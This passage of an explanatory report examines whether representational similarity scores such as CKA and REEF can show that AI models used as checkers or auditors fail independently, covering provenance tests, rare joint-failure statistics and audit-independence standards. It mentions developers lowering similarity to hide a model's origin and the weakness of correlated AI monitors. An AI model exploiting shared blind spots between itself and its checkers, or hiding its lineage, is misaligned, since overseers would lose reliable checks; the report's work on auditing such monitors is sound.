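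Later tests showed a much smaller gap between related and unrelated models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied REEF to 14 possible parents from seven model families and 56 candidate descendants. All 98 related pairs scored at least 0.5, the usual threshold for calling two models related, but so did all 672 unrelated pairs, which averaged 0.73. In a smaller comparison, debiased CKA averaged 0.80 for related pairs and 0.65 for unrelated ones, but one Qwen model still scored higher with a model it did not derive from than with its own instruction-tuned version. The wide gap that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore be peculiar to Llama-2-7B, the parent in most of their tests.

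REEF is more useful for ranking candidates than for applying a fixed threshold. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) ranked up to 19 candidate parents for each of 22 models whose parents were documented. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21.

Two models can also score high when neither derives from the other. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) used calibrated CKA to compare vision models. The median was 0.67 for pairs from the same family and 0.55 for unrelated pairs, but 0.78 among seven ResNet-50 models trained independently with different recipes. A score of 0.78 is therefore not strong evidence of copying, though 0.99 would be.

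A low score is even weaker evidence of separate origins. Tang and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.42 between Llama-2-7B and a pruned and retrained descendant, although Zhang and colleagues had measured 0.97 for the same pair. Both papers describe the same layer, question set and number of questions, so the gap may come from a smaller detail, such as which 200 questions each team drew. A developer might also lower CKA deliberately to hide a model's origin, since this need not change the model's outputs. However, when Zhang and colleagues tried to evade their own test by fine-tuning, the models became unusable.

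Anyone who can record a model's activations can usually inspect its weights too. *SELF* (2025) compared both approaches on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one method that compares weights scored 0.99, and REEF, which compares activations, scored 0.88. REEF does better on models whose weights have changed greatly, so an investigator could reasonably use both.

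Even proof that two models have separate origins would not show that they learned from different data. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models from different vendors typically share public training data.

### Different computation

A similarity score is most relevant to the claim that two models compute differently, but the score depends on which part of the computation a researcher compares. Tang and colleagues found that unrelated models looked alike when compared at one layer. They also measured how strongly each layer changed the representation, how that strength varied across layers, and how far the representation had moved from its starting point. A score based on these measurements correctly classified every pair as related or unrelated.

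A developer could defend a narrow claim, such as "debiased CKA is 0.3 at the final hidden layer on these 2,000 medical questions". This score would not show whether the readouts use the directions in which the models differ.

Comparing two models' outputs provides a partial check on a similarity metric. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, if the outputs differ substantially and the models' readouts cannot account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. A metric that gives such a pair a near-perfect score at every layer has failed to detect that difference. However, similar outputs do not imply similar representations.

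### From common origin to shared failure

Two models with a common origin are likely to share failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two instances of the same model both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Replacing one instance with a different model weakened the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not weaken it further. One of the replacement models was also less capable, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of lower ability.

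Shared mistakes can reveal that two models have a common origin. *Stemma* (2026) selects 40 questions on which the suspected parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, then counts how often the suspected descendant gives the same answer. The method scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so descendants evidently keep many of their parent's unusual mistakes. But the questions are not a random sample, so the count does not estimate how often the two models fail together in ordinary use.

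REEF is good at detecting copies because it is robust to changes such as further training, but that robustness also makes it a poor guide to errors. Llemma's extra training was meant to change which mathematics problems the model could solve, yet its CKA with Llama-2-7B was still 0.996. A score that changes so little after so much training cannot show how many of the parent model's mistakes the descendant still makes.

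### Why rare failures make a proxy tempting

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%, or one input in 10,000. A tester who sees no joint failures in n tests can conclude with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than r if

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05$$

For r = 0.0001, n must be about 30,000. The tester therefore needs 30,000 labelled inputs without a single joint failure.

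Two independent models would usually not pass this test, because they would fail together about three times in 30,000 inputs on average and have only a 5% chance of never doing so. The tester has to allow some margin, for example by asking whether the joint failure rate is below 0.02%, twice the independent rate. Twelve or fewer joint failures in 100,000 inputs would show this, and an independent pair would pass about 79% of the time.

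Strong dependence takes far fewer tests to detect. With an error correlation of 0.3, the same two models would fail together on 0.31% of inputs. The chance of seeing at least two joint failures in 1,000 tests would be about 81%, compared with less than 0.5% if the models failed independently.

Even a small shared cause can account for most joint failures when failures are rare. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model of this from reliability engineering. A shared cause makes both models fail with probability γ, and otherwise each fails independently with probability q:

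$$\text{joint failure rate} = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^2$$

If a tenth of each model's failures come from the shared cause, γ is 0.1% and q is about 0.9%. The joint failure rate is then 0.11%, about eleven times the independent rate. Adding more models exposed to the same cause cannot bring the joint rate below 0.1%.

The shared cause of failure may lie outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the example of three different models that all read the same corrupted data. Comparing their activations on clean data would not predict this failure.

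A researcher can compare activations on a million unlabelled inputs more easily than label 30,000. But validating a similarity score as a proxy for joint failure at these error rates would require joint failure counts for many pairs of models, each based on tens of thousands of labelled tests. Researchers have mostly studied much more common errors. In Usama and Chang's experiment, for example, pairs of models failed together on an average of 29% of the problems. Errors on difficult exam questions may have different causes from errors on one routine input in a hundred, so a score that could predict the exam errors well would still need to be tested on the rare ones.

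An operator with a record of one model's failures can take the more direct approach of testing the second model on those cases. If the second model fails independently, it should fail on 1% of them, the same rate as elsewhere. If it fails on none of 300 recorded failures, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such cases is at most 1%. An independent model would again have only a 5% chance of that result, so the operator would need more cases to allow a margin. Collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 uses of a model that fails 1% of the time, but many operators will already have such records.

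Ghanem proposes a similar measurement for models that check code. The tester measures how often the checker misses flaws made by the model that wrote the code, then divides that rate by how often the checker misses flaws planted independently. If the checker misses 30% of the writing model's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, whereas independent failures would give a ratio of 1. The comparison is fair only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones.

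### Conditions for using a score as evidence

Anyone who offers a similarity score as evidence should choose the layers, inputs, metrics and preprocessing before seeing any results. *SELF* shows how much the inputs alone can matter. It reports REEF scores between Llama-2-7B and the same seven unrelated models on five sets of text:

| Text | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.19 | 0.24 |
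| Privacy (ConfAIde) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.59 | 0.68 |

A seller could make these models look different by comparing them on TruthfulQA, and a rival could make them look related by comparing them on film reviews. The inputs should come from the domain where the operator is worried about shared failure.

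In addition to a null calibration of the score, a buyer should know what scores are normal for independently trained models. Tang and colleagues compared seven such language models and found that debiased CKA between pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. A score of 0.65 is therefore ordinary, and a seller could not use it as proof of unusual diversity.

The developer should also report several metrics built on different principles, such as CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap, even when they disagree.

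The hardest condition to meet is showing that the score predicts joint failures for new pairs of models better than accuracy, model family and output tests already do. A researcher could test this by repeating Tieman and Markou's analysis with CKA in place of their output-based score, ideally in the version that removes each model's general tendencies from both the score and the shared errors.

Tieman and Markou's results also show why one successful benchmark would not be enough. Their main correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the uncertainty interval excluded zero on only four. The held-out pairs should also consist of new models. Otherwise, a score could seem to predict those pairs only because both models in each had already appeared in other pairs.

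No internal similarity score appears to have met this condition yet. Until one does, a low score can describe how two models differ internally, but it cannot justify running fewer tests for joint failure.

### Closed models and existing standards

Outsiders cannot compute these scores for closed models, but they can still run tests on their outputs, including some tests of which model another was derived from. For example, Zeng and colleagues' method uses only the probabilities that a model gives to four answer options, and it ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases.

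Two companies could have their models compared without revealing their weights. CKA requires only each model's table of dot products between inputs, so each company could compute its table on agreed inputs and send it to an auditor. The auditor would have to trust that neither company had altered its table. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audit evidence by who could have tampered with it, with records that a provider controls near the bottom and records produced on hardware that can prove what it ran at the top.

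No standard, regulator or AI laboratory appears to use representational similarity scores as evidence that models fail independently. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory helped develop REEF, but it is meant to detect copied models.

Existing rules mostly define independence in terms of people and money. Ghanem writes that the software verification standard IEEE 1012 requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two organisations could meet all three requirements while using the same AI model. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a 2026 UK government toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector calls for testing by people outside the project team but does not specify how independent they must be.

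Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grading an AI auditor from 0 to 3 by what it shares with the system under audit, including the model family, training data, tools, safeguards and hosting. Their scheme uses an inventory of components instead of a similarity score, and it assumes that developers disclose their models' origins truthfully. A very high score on a test like REEF would be a reason to question a developer's claim that two models had nothing in common.

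### Choosing which pairs to test first

A similarity score is most useful before testing begins, when a bad ranking does little harm. Suppose a buyer has 20 candidate checkers for one main model but can test only five thoroughly. Very high scores could identify likely copies of the main model, which the buyer could drop or give a short test of 1,000 inputs. A test of that size would usually expose strong dependence.

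Choosing the candidates with the lowest scores would be riskier, because the least similar pair in Potter and colleagues' study was two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3. The buyer should also consider accuracy, known origins and any existing output tests, and still test every checker it intends to use.

The ranking saves little if the buyer can run every model on the same labelled questions, because one set of answers per model is enough to compare every pair. It saves more when each test is expensive, for example when specialists must review the answers or an AI agent must complete a long task. If the buyer also tests a few randomly chosen candidates, the results will help show whether choosing by similarity score worked better than choosing at random.
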